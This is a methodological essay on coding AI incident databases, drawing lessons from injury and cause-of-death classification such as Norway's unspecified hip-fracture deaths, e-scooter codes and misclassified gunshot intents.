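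The MIT domain taxonomy mixes harms with other kinds of category, although Sidhu and colleagues place it among the taxonomies that classify harm. "Unfair discrimination" and "environmental harm" are harms, but "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" describes what a malicious person did, and "lack of capability or robustness" describes why a system failed. The totals on the AIID's page are consistent with one domain per incident, so the classifier has to decide whether the harm, the malicious act or the reason for the failure matters most before choosing a domain.

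The Facebook arrest fits three of the narrower domains because the translation system lacked capability, produced false information, and performed unequally across groups, working less well for speakers of Arabic dialects. A fake sexual image of a real person fits at least two, because the definition of fraud and manipulation includes humiliating or sexual imagery and the definition of toxic content includes pornography.

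This makes the totals hard to interpret. The page shows 261 incidents under system failures and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. If the classifier had given discrimination priority whenever both applied, some of the 261 would have been counted there instead. The 219 isn't a full count of incidents involving discrimination or toxicity, because others are probably filed under their causes.

Letting coders choose several categories solves this problem, but the category counts can then no longer be added together, because some records are counted more than once. Kumar and colleagues map their records to a list of ten agent security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Its categories overlap, so the 451 records within its scope have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. An analyst can still count the records with a given code. The registry uses these codes for searching, not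 for estimating how common each mechanism is.

Separate axes remove the overlap between causes and harms, but an incident can still need several values on one axis. GMF coders assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes to each incident, because AI failures often have several causes.

### Coding a fatal crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety operator was at the wheel. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the car's AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised the person late.

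The MIT domain taxonomy has a category called "lack of capability or robustness", which contains 253 incidents. It would fit both a fatal failure and an incident at a Scottish football club, where an automated camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. An analyst with only this label could count failures of unreliable systems but could not tell which ones were fatal.

The next table codes the crash on separate axes taken from several schemes. The codes are examples of how the published definitions might apply, not the labels in the AIID.

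| Axis | Code | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (CSET) | Death; harm occurred | How many AI incidents killed someone? |
| Sector (CSET) | Transportation | How many of those were in transport? |
| Autonomy (CSET) | A human could override the system | How often did supervision fail to prevent harm? |
| Test status (CSET) | Developer's test in real conditions | Do tests endanger the public? |
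| Goal (GMF) | Autonomous driving | Which faults recur in self-driving cars? |
| Failure cause (GMF) | Misclassified a pedestrian | Do other kinds of system share this fault? |
| Intent (MIT causal) | Unintentional | How much recorded harm is deliberate? |
| Adversary (Agent Incident Registry) | None | Would better security have helped? |

Some of the axes are hard to apply. MIT's definition of deployment requires end users, so a developer's test car is arguably pre-deployment even on a public road. CSET avoids this by recording who ran a test and whether it took place in controlled or real conditions. For MIT's main cause field, coders must also choose between the AI system, which recognised the pedestrian late, and the humans who designed, tested and supervised it.

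A list of mechanisms can leave out crashes entirely. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 of their records as outside the OWASP list, mostly failures of perception and planning in machines such as cars. Their registry includes 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of them involved realised harm. An agency that used the OWASP list as its only taxonomy would therefore have no category for many failures that hurt people.

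Jabin argues more generally, in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, that adding categories only shifts where information is lost, because incidents involving health software often come from interactions between the software, the staff and the way they work. In the Arizona crash, separate codes for a misclassified pedestrian and a human supervisor don't explain why the supervisor failed to prevent the collision. ICD-11 partly addresses this problem for harm caused by health care. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* describes how coders link a cause, a mechanism and an injury in one cluster. The cluster preserves which cause belongs with which injury, but a database still needs a written description of the sequence of events.

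### Checking one axis against another

Separate axes also let an analyst check whether a striking pattern has an ordinary explanation. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems that acted themselves, 8% of those involving simple assistants had realised harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. This difference alone doesn't establish that autonomy makes harm far more likely, so the table splits the same records by how the event became public.

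| Records with realised harm | Assistants | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each row, the two kinds of system look much more alike. Most of the overall gap exists because security researchers publish many demonstrations against assistants, and demonstrations rarely hurt anyone. Seven records is too few for a firm comparison, and autonomy may still matter in ways that public disclosures don't show. But this check was possible only because the registry coded outcome and disclosure route separately, where a short list might have combined them into one "incident type".

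### One official taxonomy or several

Hoffmann and Frase want taxonomies to share a common structure. They note that the AIID and AIAAIC both show steep growth but very different totals, and they worry that analysts using different sources will make recommendations that nobody can compare. Under their proposal, each organisation could still adapt the shared framework if it documents its changes.

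The people who run the AI Incident Database (AIID) have never wanted a single official taxonomy. In 2021, the AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* argued that reasonable people would have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. Each taxonomy's contributors remain responsible for it, but the AIID's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets standards for new ones. They shouldn't substantially duplicate existing taxonomies, their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and they should ideally map onto other major taxonomies.

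Sidhu and colleagues broadly support having several taxonomies. They argue that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because the definitions determine who has to report what, whereas taxonomies designed for different questions can coexist. Injury surveillance practice supports this view. *Design and characteristics of the national Danish injury cohort (NDIC)* describes how Denmark uses ICD-10 together with a Nordic classification of external causes.

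The stronger argument for an official taxonomy is coverage. US death records use ICD-10 for every death, so even a crude category's count covers the whole country. The AIID prefers contributors who will keep coding new incidents, but its policy doesn't require this. When CSET released its first taxonomy, the AIID announced that CSET had applied it to every incident then in the database. By June 2023, only 100 of the database's more than 540 incidents had annotations from that taxonomy.

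A database can host several taxonomies, but coders have to fill in at least a few basic fields for every record. ICECI's division into a core and optional modules is a good model. For AI incidents, the core could be the type of harm, whether the harm occurred, the purpose of the system and whether anyone intended the outcome. News reports usually include all of this information. The technical causes of failure could go in an optional module.

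### Trends from partly classified records

Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's (AIID's) taxonomies to the full database. The AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* page, which covers the second CSET edition, has 268 entries by sector. Even if each entry is a different incident, the page covers no more than 18% of the May 2026 total. The 988 incidents with MIT labels make up about two-thirds of that total. Coverage is better outside the AIID's own pages. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* reports that a language model pipeline has classified every AIID incident by the MIT taxonomies.

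The classified incidents probably aren't a random sample, which makes partial coverage a bigger problem. The AI Incident Database's page of GMF labels lists autonomous driving as the most common known goal, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24 and chatbots with 18. In the MIT pipeline's classifications, systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents, after a dramatic rise since 2022. The most likely explanation for the difference is that GMF coders mostly worked on older incidents. If so, a chart of GMF labels by year would fall because fewer recent incidents were coded, and readers could mistake this for a decline in AI failures.

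The same bias seems to affect the MIT labels. Of the 988 incidents on the AIID's page, 416 (42%) are intentional, whereas the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* reports about half for the full dataset. The proportion of intentional incidents has been rising, so leaving out recent incidents would lower the share on the AIID's page, though changes to the pipeline could also contribute to the difference.

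Even with full coverage, a trend is unreliable if the categories overlap. In the MIT pipeline's classifications, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. As with AIM's theme shares, growth in fraud alone could explain the fall. The pipeline also assigns only one domain to an incident in which a scammer exploits an unreliable system. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* partly makes up for this by classifying harm separately.

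Human coders can produce a usable trend from a sample of incidents. If they coded 100 randomly chosen incidents from each year and found that 30% involved physical injury, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Coding each year's sample would take five to eight and a half hours at GMF's faster speed.

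## Handling "other", "unspecified" and "undetermined"

Every axis needs a residual category for records that fit none of the specific ones. British police crash forms show how different those records can be. The forms have no vehicle type for electric scooters, so officers choose "other vehicle" and describe the scooter in a free text field. From these descriptions, the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) counted 1,096 injured e-scooter riders in 2024. The department also wanted to know how many were on rental scooters from the government's trials, but for 223 of the 363 riders hurt in trial areas outside London, the police records didn't give the type of scooter.

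A new vehicle category would make e-scooters easier to count, because officers already know what they are looking at. It wouldn't help with the rentals, because nobody wrote down whether the scooter was rented. Sources can also contradict each other, as when a rider says the scooter was rented and the rental company has no record of the trip. Each situation needs a different repair:

| What the coder faces | Usual label | Repair |
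|---|---|---|
| The fact is known, but no category fits | Other specified | Read the descriptions and add a category if a theme recurs |
| The source doesn't give the fact | Unspecified | Ask someone, link another record or, failing that, estimate |
| The evidence conflicts | Undetermined | Have someone weigh the evidence, and publish a range if the doubt remains |

ICD-10 doesn't fully separate "unspecified" from "undetermined". Its code Y34, "unspecified event, undetermined intent", combines missing information about what happened with an unresolved question about intent.

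The distinction also affects the counts. Correctly describing an e-scooter under "other vehicle" doesn't make the count of motorcycles less certain, but an unspecified record could belong to any category. The department therefore gives a range for rental casualties outside London, from the 79 that officers recorded to 302 if all 223 unknown scooters were rentals. If 56% of the unknown scooters were rentals, as among the known ones, the total would be about 205. The department didn't make this estimate because officers had recorded the type in fewer than half of the cases.

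### Norway's unexplained hip fractures

ICD-10 code X59, "exposure to unspecified factor", is for deaths where the certificate describes an injury but not how it happened. In *Injury death certificates without specification of the circumstances*, Ellingsen, Ebbing and colleagues (2018) found that 6,440 (25.8%) of Norway's 24,963 injury deaths from 2005 to 2014 had this code. The typical case was an elderly woman who broke a hip and died in a nursing home. Of the people with this code, 79% had a hip or thigh injury, and fewer than 4% had an autopsy.

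The doctor who signs such a certificate often sees the patient days or weeks after the injury and may not know how it happened. Many of the doctors also didn't regard a hip fracture as an accident. Until 2005, a national rule required coders to count many of these deaths as falls.

Ellingsen and colleagues used redistribution, the statistical reassignment of vaguely coded records to their probable specific categories:

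1. They set aside the X59 deaths. The remaining 18,523 had known causes, which they sorted into six groups: road traffic accidents, falls, poisonings, suicide, homicide, and other accidents or undetermined events.
2. They randomly chose two-thirds of the known deaths to train a model and kept the rest to test it.
3. They fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each of the six causes from what the record does contain. The predictors were age, sex, nature of the injury, place of death, type of autopsy (if any), period, and whether the certificate gave the scene of the injury.
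4. They assigned each test death to its most probable cause and compared this with the recorded one.
5. They applied the model to the X59 deaths, then repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with new random splits.

The model classified 71% of the test deaths correctly, with a kappa of 0.64. It was better at telling falls from everything else, identifying 85% of the falls and correctly ruling out a fall for 96% of the other deaths. It assigned 97.4% of the X59 deaths to falls. Counting these deaths as falls raised the number of fatal falls over the decade from 4,218 to about 10,490, and the annual rate from 10.3 to 25.9 per 100,000 people.

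The main assumption is that vaguely coded deaths resemble deaths of known cause with the same recorded traits. The test in step 4 can't check this because it uses only deaths of known cause. Suppose doctors reported ordinary falls but left the circumstances blank when they suspected violence. The model would then perform just as well on the test deaths but be wrong about the X59 deaths.

The Norwegian registry was able to check by writing to the certifying doctors about 559 of the 591 X59 deaths in 2015. It got 379 replies, of which 291 were informative. Among these, 257 deaths (88%) were falls, 15 were suicides, and 15 weren't injury deaths because the underlying cause was a disease. The model could not have identified the non-injury deaths because it had no category for them. It also assigned only 1.7% of X59 deaths to suicide, compared with 5% in the informative replies.

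Assigning each death to its most probable cause explains part of the gap. The study's percentages imply that falls caused about 96% of the deaths with hip or thigh injuries and a known cause. By the same probabilities, about 4% of the 5,103 X59 deaths with such injuries had other causes, but the model assigned all but one to falls. The 2015 inquiries found a specific cause for 214 such deaths, and 94% of them were falls. Dividing each death among the causes according to its probabilities would probably have given a better total.

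The next table shows how much the results depend on the method. The row based on the letters assumes that the 2015 replies also represent the earlier decade and the doctors who didn't answer.

| Treatment of the 6,440 X59 deaths | Fatal falls, 2005–2014 |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4,218 |
| Divide them like all known injury deaths, ignoring age and injury | about 5,700 |
| Apply the 88% from the doctors' letters | about 9,900 |
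| Apply the regression model | about 10,490 |
| Count them all as falls | 10,658 |

The model's figure is probably a little high, but official statistics were clearly missing more than half of Norway's fatal falls. Dividing the vaguely coded deaths proportionally among the specific causes would have recovered only about a quarter of the missing falls.

### Garbage codes around the world

Epidemiologists call X59 a garbage code, a cause-of-death code that is too vague to be useful or that cannot be an underlying cause of death. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, encounters many garbage codes and sorts them into four classes by how much each code leaves open. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes these classes. The last column of this table adds invented equivalents for the cause of an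 AI incident.

| Class | What the code leaves open | Example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost everything, including whether the cause was a disease or an injury | Sepsis | Unclear whether the AI system or a person failed |
| 2 | The cause, within one broad group | Unspecified unintentional injury | The AI system failed, but nobody knows how |
| 3 | The cause, within a narrower group | Cancer of an ill-defined site | It failed to recognise something |
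| 4 | Only the subtype | Unspecified stroke | It failed to recognise a pedestrian, for unknown technical reasons |

Classes 1 and 2 matter most for policy. In 2015, or the nearest year with data, they made up 3.7% to 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the country. An AI taxonomy with nested categories would let coders record the partial knowledge in the lower rows, which would be lost under a single "unclear" category.

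For X59, the Global Burden of Disease researchers use certificates that list the injuries. They calculate how common each combination of injuries is among X59 deaths, and how often each combination has a given cause among deaths with known causes. Then they add up the products:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{X59}) = \sum_{\text{injuries}} P(\text{injuries} \mid \text{X59}) \times P(\text{cause} \mid \text{injuries})$$

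Suppose 80% of X59 deaths involve a hip fracture and 20% a head injury. Suppose also that, among deaths with a known cause, falls cause 95% of those involving a hip fracture and 40% of those involving a head injury. The share of X59 deaths to assign to falls is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%. The researchers then fit a statistical model to estimate shares for countries without such detailed certificates.

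The researchers use this approach, called multiple cause analysis, to reassign about 32% of all garbage-coded deaths. They reassign another 28%, including unspecified strokes, based on how specific codes become more common as vague ones become rarer. Deaths coded to impairments such as anaemia make up less than 1%, and the researchers divide these using estimates of how much disability each disease causes. They divide the remaining 40% in proportion to deaths with known causes among people of the same age and sex in the same place and year.

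Proportional division assumes that every underlying cause is equally likely to get a vague code. This could be badly wrong for injuries. By the Norwegian model's estimates, about 60% of fatal falls had been coded to X59, but only 2% of suicides. Multiple cause analysis relies partly on the study's own earlier estimates, so if one edition overestimates a cause, the next may too.

These corrections can be large. In France, redistribution and related adjustments raised the 2015 count of fatal falls from 7,590 to 18,247. Johnson and colleagues still regard better death certificates as the real solution.

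### How much vagueness is too much

Ellingsen and colleagues cite a comparison of Australia, Sweden, Taiwan and the United States in which X59 made up between 7% and 33% of unintentional injury deaths. They also cite Bhalla and colleagues, who considered a country's injury death data good if fewer than 20% of the deaths had garbage codes. Only 20 of 83 countries met this standard, and Norway would not have, since X59 alone made up 25.8% of its injury deaths.

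A simple calculation shows what a limit of 20% allows. Let *s* be the share of all records in a specific category and *r* the share that are unspecified or undetermined. If the specific codes are correct, then

$$s \leq \text{true share} \leq s + r$$

In Norway, falls accounted for 16.9% of injury deaths and the unspecified code X59 for 25.8%, so the true share of falls was somewhere between 16.9% and 42.7%. A database that just meets the 20% limit could understate a category by 20 percentage points. The right limit therefore depends on what the data will be used for. Someone who wants to detect a 5-point change needs either a much smaller vague share or a good reason to think that the vague records haven't changed.

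A limit also has to apply to the combined share of all the vague codes. In WHO data, Azerbaijan coded 82.6% of its deaths from external causes to Y34, while Norway used Y34 only twice in ten years and relied on X59 instead. No country had a high share of both, so Azerbaijan would have met a limit on X59 alone.

The Global Burden of Disease study combines vagueness with missing deaths in one score:

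$$\text{share well certified} = \text{completeness} \times (1 - \text{share in classes 1 and 2})$$

A country that registers 90% of its deaths and gives 20% of those a major garbage code scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. We can calculate the second factor for an AI incident database but not the first, because nobody knows how many incidents the database misses.

A low residual share can also be misleading. A default rule, which tells coders which category to use when the record lacks the information, reduces the share without adding any facts. This happens with the intent of some firearm injuries.

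### Electric scooters before and after their own codes

New mechanisms should appear first in "other specified", since the coder knows what happened but has no category for it. British road statistics use their "other vehicle" category in roughly this way. The government introduced it with a text field in 2011, and uses the descriptions to decide when a new vehicle type is needed. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2021) gave the first annual count of e-scooter casualties, 484 in 2020, and announced a future category for "powered personal transporters". The 2024 count of 1,390 still came from free text.

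Free text made it possible to count e-scooters before they had a category, but the count depends on what officers write. "Scooter" can also mean a type of motorcycle, a mobility scooter or a child's toy, so the department told forces to be more specific. Greater Manchester Police recorded no e-scooter casualties in 2020 and 26 in 2024. Better descriptions could explain some of that increase.

In the United States, many e-scooter injuries went into the wrong specific categories instead. Rental e-scooters spread rapidly in 2017, but hospitals had no code for them until October 2020. Pourmand, Boniface and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of Automated Keyword Search to Identify E-Scooter Injuries*, searched 186,987 emergency department records from March 2017 to June 2019 for the letters "scoot". They read the 890 matching charts and confirmed 235 e-scooter cases, of which 185 had an external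 cause code:

| Code on the chart | Patients |
|---|---|
| Motorised mobility scooter | 58 |
| Unpowered scooter | 40 |
| No mention of a scooter (many were falls or motor vehicle collisions) | 87 |

None of the scooter codes fit the device. An agency that looked for new mechanisms only in its residual categories would have missed at least the 98 patients in the first two rows. The mobility scooter codes might have been a clue, since the median age of the 235 patients was 31.

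Other researchers also had to search clinicians' notes. *Injuries Associated With Standing Electric Scooter Use* searched records from two Los Angeles emergency departments for "scooter" and the rental brands "bird" and "lime". *E-scooter related injuries* searched 36 million notes and separated confirmed cases from possible ones, such as a 13-year-old who "fell off a scooter" that might have been a toy.

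The new codes made national estimates much easier. White, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scooter and Bicycle Healthcare Utilization in U.S. Emergency Departments*, used them to estimate 20,988 e-scooter visits in 2021, the first full year with the codes. But they left out patients aged 65 or over and those with neurological disorders, in case coders were still confusing e-scooters with mobility aids even after the new codes were added.

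### What AI databases do with uncertain records

AI products change faster than vehicles. In a thought experiment, Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of methods or technologies from before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The American e-scooter cases suggest that coders might instead put new systems into old categories that roughly fit. For example, "human language technologies", an application area suggested in the CSET taxonomy, covers both a simple translation tool and a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The share of incidents coded "other" could stay low while such a category became too broad to be useful.

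CSET's coders can also answer "maybe" to many questions, but the definitions in the AI Incident Database give this answer several meanings:

| Question | When coders express doubt | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system used in entertainment? | "Maybe" if they can't determine the sector | More information |
| Was an AI system involved? | "Maybe" if it is hard to tell AI from other automation | A clearer definition |
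| Can the harm be linked to the technology? | "Maybe" if the link is unclear | More information or an expert's judgement |
| Did someone suffer discrimination? | "Unsure" if accounts conflict | Someone to weigh the accounts |

Adding up the "maybes" across fields would therefore give a meaningless total. CSET handles the sector field better, with separate values for "other" and "unclear". The AI Incident Database charts show three "other" and one "unclear" among 268 sector entries, or 1.5% together. By contrast, the guidance warns coders that they probably won't have enough information about the technical methods behind a system and tells them to enter "unclear".

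The MIT AI Incident Tracker fails to make a similar distinction. It now rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. An analyst can't tell from that rating whether a report described a trivial financial loss or didn't mention money.

The GMF taxonomy of technical causes needs no "other" category, because coders can create a new label whenever none fits. When a cause is missing, Pittaras and McGregor have coders infer it from similar incidents. This resembles the Norwegian method, with an expert in place of the regression, and it also assumes that unexplained cases resemble explained ones. It could become circular, since later coders may rely on labels that were themselves only "potential". But the "known" and "potential" markers let an analyst exclude the inferred labels,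 which isn't possible when someone has overwritten a vague code.

The Agent Incident Registry's coders marked records outside the OWASP list as out of scope instead of leaving them blank, which distinguishes them from records that nobody could classify. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) takes the same approach to 6,639 incidents, which three language models sorted into 20 categories or "out of scope". That label is correct for a biased hiring tool, for example, because the list covers language model vulnerabilities. Incidents the models couldn't agree on stay in a separate tier. Their disagreement identifies hard cases but doesn't show whether the evidence is poor or the categories overlap.

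In the registry, 113 of 487 records (23%) still have "other" as the code for how the event began. Kumar and colleagues kept the original wording for these records, so they can search it for new groups.

They also flagged records where it is debatable whether an AI agent acted or had some other role. Among the 380 records in which coders decided the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues then reassigned the debatable records to make this share as low as possible, which gave 27%, and as high as possible, which gave 42%. When evidence conflicts, reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure, and calculating it takes very little work once the flags exist.

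### Publishing, reviewing and splitting the residual

An AI database should publish its residual share separately for each axis and each reason, because a total would combine problems that need different fixes. The denominator should contain only records that somebody has tried to code. Paeth and colleagues reported that 214 incidents had CSET labels in 2024. The rest of the database had not been coded, so those records should not count as unclear. Technical failures also need their own count. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, lost nine records because a language model's output had the wrong format.

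That classification left only 67 of 6,893 records (1%) with "other" as their only label. This figure can understate how often the categories failed to fit, because each record can have up to five labels. If a company responded in four ways and only one fitted a category, the record would not be among the 67. A database that allows several labels should also report how many individual actions or causes had no category.

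Every trend should be reported with the share of cases in residual categories such as "unspecified". Ellingsen and colleagues cite a study of older Americans in which deaths from falls appeared to rise by 77% between 1999 and 2010. Fewer death certificates left the circumstances unspecified over that period, and adjusting for this reduced the rise to 61%. Better reporting of how AI systems fail could produce a similar false increase in specific causes.

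Reviews should happen on a fixed schedule, because a new category of harm may not cause an obvious jump. The United States needed about three years to give e-scooters a code, which would be far too long for AI. Reading the "other specified" records every three months would be manageable for the databases that people edit by hand. The curators of the Agent Incident Registry could read all 113 of theirs in a few days. For a larger collection, a random sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of any mechanism that makes up 5% of the residual:

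$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

One example is easy to overlook, so a larger sample would be safer. The reviewer should also sample some of the specific categories, since many of the American e-scooter injuries were in them.

A group of similar records deserves its own category if it keeps recurring, if coders can recognise it from ordinary sources, and if a separate count would help someone decide what to do. The second condition rules out many technical causes, which news reports don't describe. Adding a category can reduce the number of "other" records but not the number of unspecified ones. If the Agent Incident Registry moved 20 of its 113 "other" records to a new category, the "other" share would fall from 23% to 19%. A new category wouldn't help with tool access, which is unknown for all 487 records.

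### When redistribution is unsafe for AI incidents

The Norwegian researchers' data included one very informative variable, the nature of the injury. Without it, their model's accuracy fell from 71% to 49%. AI incident records rarely contain anything as informative about technical causes. Knowing that a chatbot gave dangerous advice doesn't tell us whether the cause was the developer's training data, a missing safeguard or a user's deliberate manipulation.

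Incidents with known causes are also likely to differ from those with unknown causes. Outsiders usually learn why an AI system failed because the company explained it, a court obtained documents, or a researcher found the fault and published it. Companies may be more willing to explain a fault they have already fixed than one that embarrasses them. A model trained on explained incidents would then assign the easily admitted causes to too many of the unexplained ones, and tests on the explained incidents wouldn't detect the error.

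Redistribution is particularly risky for new or rare mechanisms. A model can only assign records to categories it already has, so it would misclassify the first examples of a new kind of failure as old ones. It is also less reliable for rare categories, even well-established ones. The Norwegian model identified only 41% of known homicides, although its training data included hundreds.

Changing individual records is also harder to justify for AI incidents because they often name a company, whereas recoding an X59 death as a fall only adds one to a national table. CSET tells its coders not to mark discrimination "based on expectation alone", and a statistical model's guess is only an expectation. If a database does redistribute cases, it should publish the result only as an estimated total, with a range, and leave the original codes unchanged.

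Missing injury severity in robotaxi crash reports might be a suitable case. Reporting is compulsory, the operators answer the same questions, and details such as speed and the type of road user should predict severity fairly well. The database's maintainers should still follow up a random sample of the incomplete reports, as the Norwegian registry did by writing to doctors. If they can't get answers for a reasonable share of that sample, they should publish the range and leave the records unspecified.

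## Coding consistently and measuring the errors

A specific code that is wrong looks just like a correct one, whereas a vague code at least shows that information is missing. The only way to find the wrong code is to have someone code the same record again more carefully. Miller, Azrael and colleagues did this in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (2022) for 1,227 gunshot cases treated at three US hospitals between October 2015 and December 2019. Researchers read each medical record, classified the shooting as an accident, an assault, self-harm or legal intervention (such as a police shooting), and compared their classification with the hospital's ICD code.

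### Gunshot wounds at three hospitals

Each row of the table is the researchers' decision, and each column is what the hospital's coders entered.

| Researchers' decision | Accident | Assault | Self-harm | Legal intervention | Undetermined or conflicting codes | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 148 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 168 | 88.1% |
| Assault | 234 | 555 | 0 | 2 | 46 | 837 | 66.3% |
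| Self-harm | 9 | 0 | 111 | 0 | 4 | 124 | 89.5% |
| Legal intervention | 9 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 43 | 69.8% |
| Undetermined | 32 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Total coded | 432 | 581 | 119 | 32 | 63 | 1,227 | |
| Positive predictive value | 34.3% | 95.5% | 93.3% | 93.8% | | | |

The researchers found 837 assaults and 168 accidents, but the coders had recorded 581 assaults and 432 accidents. Most of the discrepancy comes from the 234 assaults (28% of all assaults) that coders entered as accidents, which outnumbered the real accidents.

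How much these errors affect research depends on which category a study uses. A study of injuries coded as assaults would miss a third of assault victims, but nearly everyone in it would have been assaulted. Most of the patients in a study of injuries coded as accidents would also be assault victims. That study would overstate the share of accident victims who were Black, because 32% of the patients coded as accident victims were Black, compared with 14% of the real ones.

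### Why trauma registrars did better

These hospitals also employ trauma registrars, who code injuries for a separate registry. Miller and colleagues compared the registrars' codes with the researchers' decisions in 1,115 cases. The registrars identified 95.8% of assaults, and 92.8% of the cases they recorded as accidents were accidents. The registrars and the hospital coders didn't code exactly the same set of cases, partly because one hospital's registry left out patients who went home from the emergency department. But the hospital coders made similar errors with those patients and with the ones who stayed, so this omission is unlikely to explain the gap in accuracy between the two groups of coders.

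The more likely explanation is that the two groups are hired to do different jobs. Hospitals hire medical records coders mainly for billing, and the external cause code doesn't affect the bill. Registrars work only on injuries, and their job includes recording how each one happened. Special training may help registrars, but coders could have avoided many of their errors without it. In 439 of the assaults, the chart explicitly described violence or used a word like "assailant" for the shooter, yet coders entered 22% of these as accidents. They also entered 21% of the drive-by shootings as accidents.

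The study has no data on individual coders, so it can't show whether a few people make most of the errors or everyone makes occasional ones. The remedies would differ. Miller and colleagues think ordinary coders could match the registrars if supervisors checked the quality of external cause codes.

The researchers also had a detailed coding manual, which they based on the rules of a national system for recording violent deaths and revised as they worked. At least two people coded 111 of the cases, and they disagreed on six. When unclear wording caused a disagreement, the team rewrote the rule and rechecked any earlier cases it might affect, which kept the early and late cases under the same rules.

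The manual's rules also determine which codes count as correct. Under these rules, researchers infer an assault from circumstances, such as when a patient was shot while walking down the street, and 398 of the 837 assaults rest on such inferences. The registrars' agreement is some reassurance, though they could share the researchers' assumptions. Better evidence comes from an earlier study, cited by Miller and colleagues, in which patients with an "accident" code were nearly as likely to be arrested for a violent crime after leaving hospital as patients with an "assault" code. This makes sense if many of the accidents were really assaults.

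AI taxonomies also have coding manuals, but these only help if the coder uses them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* includes written rules for separating similar responses to AI incidents, such as a company's own governance changes and actions that a regulator imposes. The researchers used these rules to build the categories but didn't include them in the prompt for the language model that did the classifying. One rule also conflicts with a worked example. The rule puts regulators' fines under enforcement, but the example gives a data protection fine a financial code as well. Two people coding the same fine would probably have noticed the conflict quickly.

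### What a default rule does to a trend

Until September 2015, US hospitals used a code set called ICD-9-CM, which required coders to enter "undetermined" if the chart didn't describe the intent of a shooting. Under its successor, ICD-10-CM, they are supposed to enter "accident".

Sensitivity for assault was 77.0% in the older records and 66.3% in the newer ones. Suppose that 1,000 people are shot in assaults in the year before the switch and another 1,000 in the year after. Coders would correctly record 770 assaults in the first year and 663 in the second, so recorded assaults would appear to fall by

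$$\frac{770 - 663}{770} \approx 14\%$$

The study doesn't show that the rule caused this whole difference. The older records came only from the Boston hospital system, while the newer ones also include a Seattle hospital. Coders were also putting assaults under accidents before the switch, when only 38.0% of the injuries coded as accidents were actually accidents, barely better than 34.3%.

Coders entered 22% of assaults as accidents when the chart stated the intent explicitly, and 35% when the researchers had to infer it. If coders would have miscoded 22% of the second group even with the intent stated, the missing intent accounts for only about 51 of the 236 miscoded assaults in this breakdown. A better default would therefore prevent some errors, but most would remain.

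Miller and colleagues suggest "assault" as the default because it is the most probable intent. Snyder, Ising and Waller (2024), in *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, describe proposals to change the default to either "assault" or "undetermined". They worry that defaulting to "assault" would overstate assaults and add to the stigma on communities that already suffer the most gun violence. In their statewide ambulance records from North Carolina, 51.3% of firearm injuries were assaults, compared with 68.2% at the three urban hospitals. If the cases with no stated intent have the same mix as the rest, defaulting to "assault" would miscode about 32% of them at the three hospitals and 49% in the North Carolina records.

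"Undetermined" seems the better choice for statistics. It leaves the count of assaults too low, but analysts can see how many records are in doubt and estimate how many of those were assaults. If a coder guesses instead, the guess is recorded as fact and is hard to find later.

Language models need default rules as well. Mengesha and colleagues use a model to search incident databases, and they sensibly instruct it to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. However, their software also applies that label when it can't get a usable reply from the model after several attempts, which mixes technical failures with real ambiguity.

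### Correcting a count from an audited sample

An error table like the one above lets an analyst correct the totals without knowing which individual records are wrong. Combining everything except assault into one group keeps the arithmetic short. The coders correctly identified 555 of 837 assaults (66.3%) and miscoded 26 of the 390 other cases (6.7%) as assaults.

There are two ways to use these figures. The first uses predictive values. In the audit, 95.5% of the cases that coders called assaults were assaults, and so were 43.7% of the cases that they called something else. If a later year has *A* coded assaults and *B* other cases, then

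$$\text{true assaults} \approx 0.955A + 0.437B$$

The second uses the coders' error rates. Let *N* be the total number of cases, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of other cases that coders enter as assaults. Then

$$\text{true assaults} \approx \frac{A - fN}{s - f}$$

Both formulas give the right answer for the hospitals in the audit. The next table tries them on 1,000 hypothetical patients elsewhere.

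| Per 1,000 patients | True assaults | Coded assaults | Corrected with predictive values | Corrected with error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three hospitals | 682 | 474 | 682 | 682 |
| Fewer assaults, same coding | 513 | 373 | 630 | 513 |
| Fewer assaults, worse coding | 513 | 130 | 504 | 106 |

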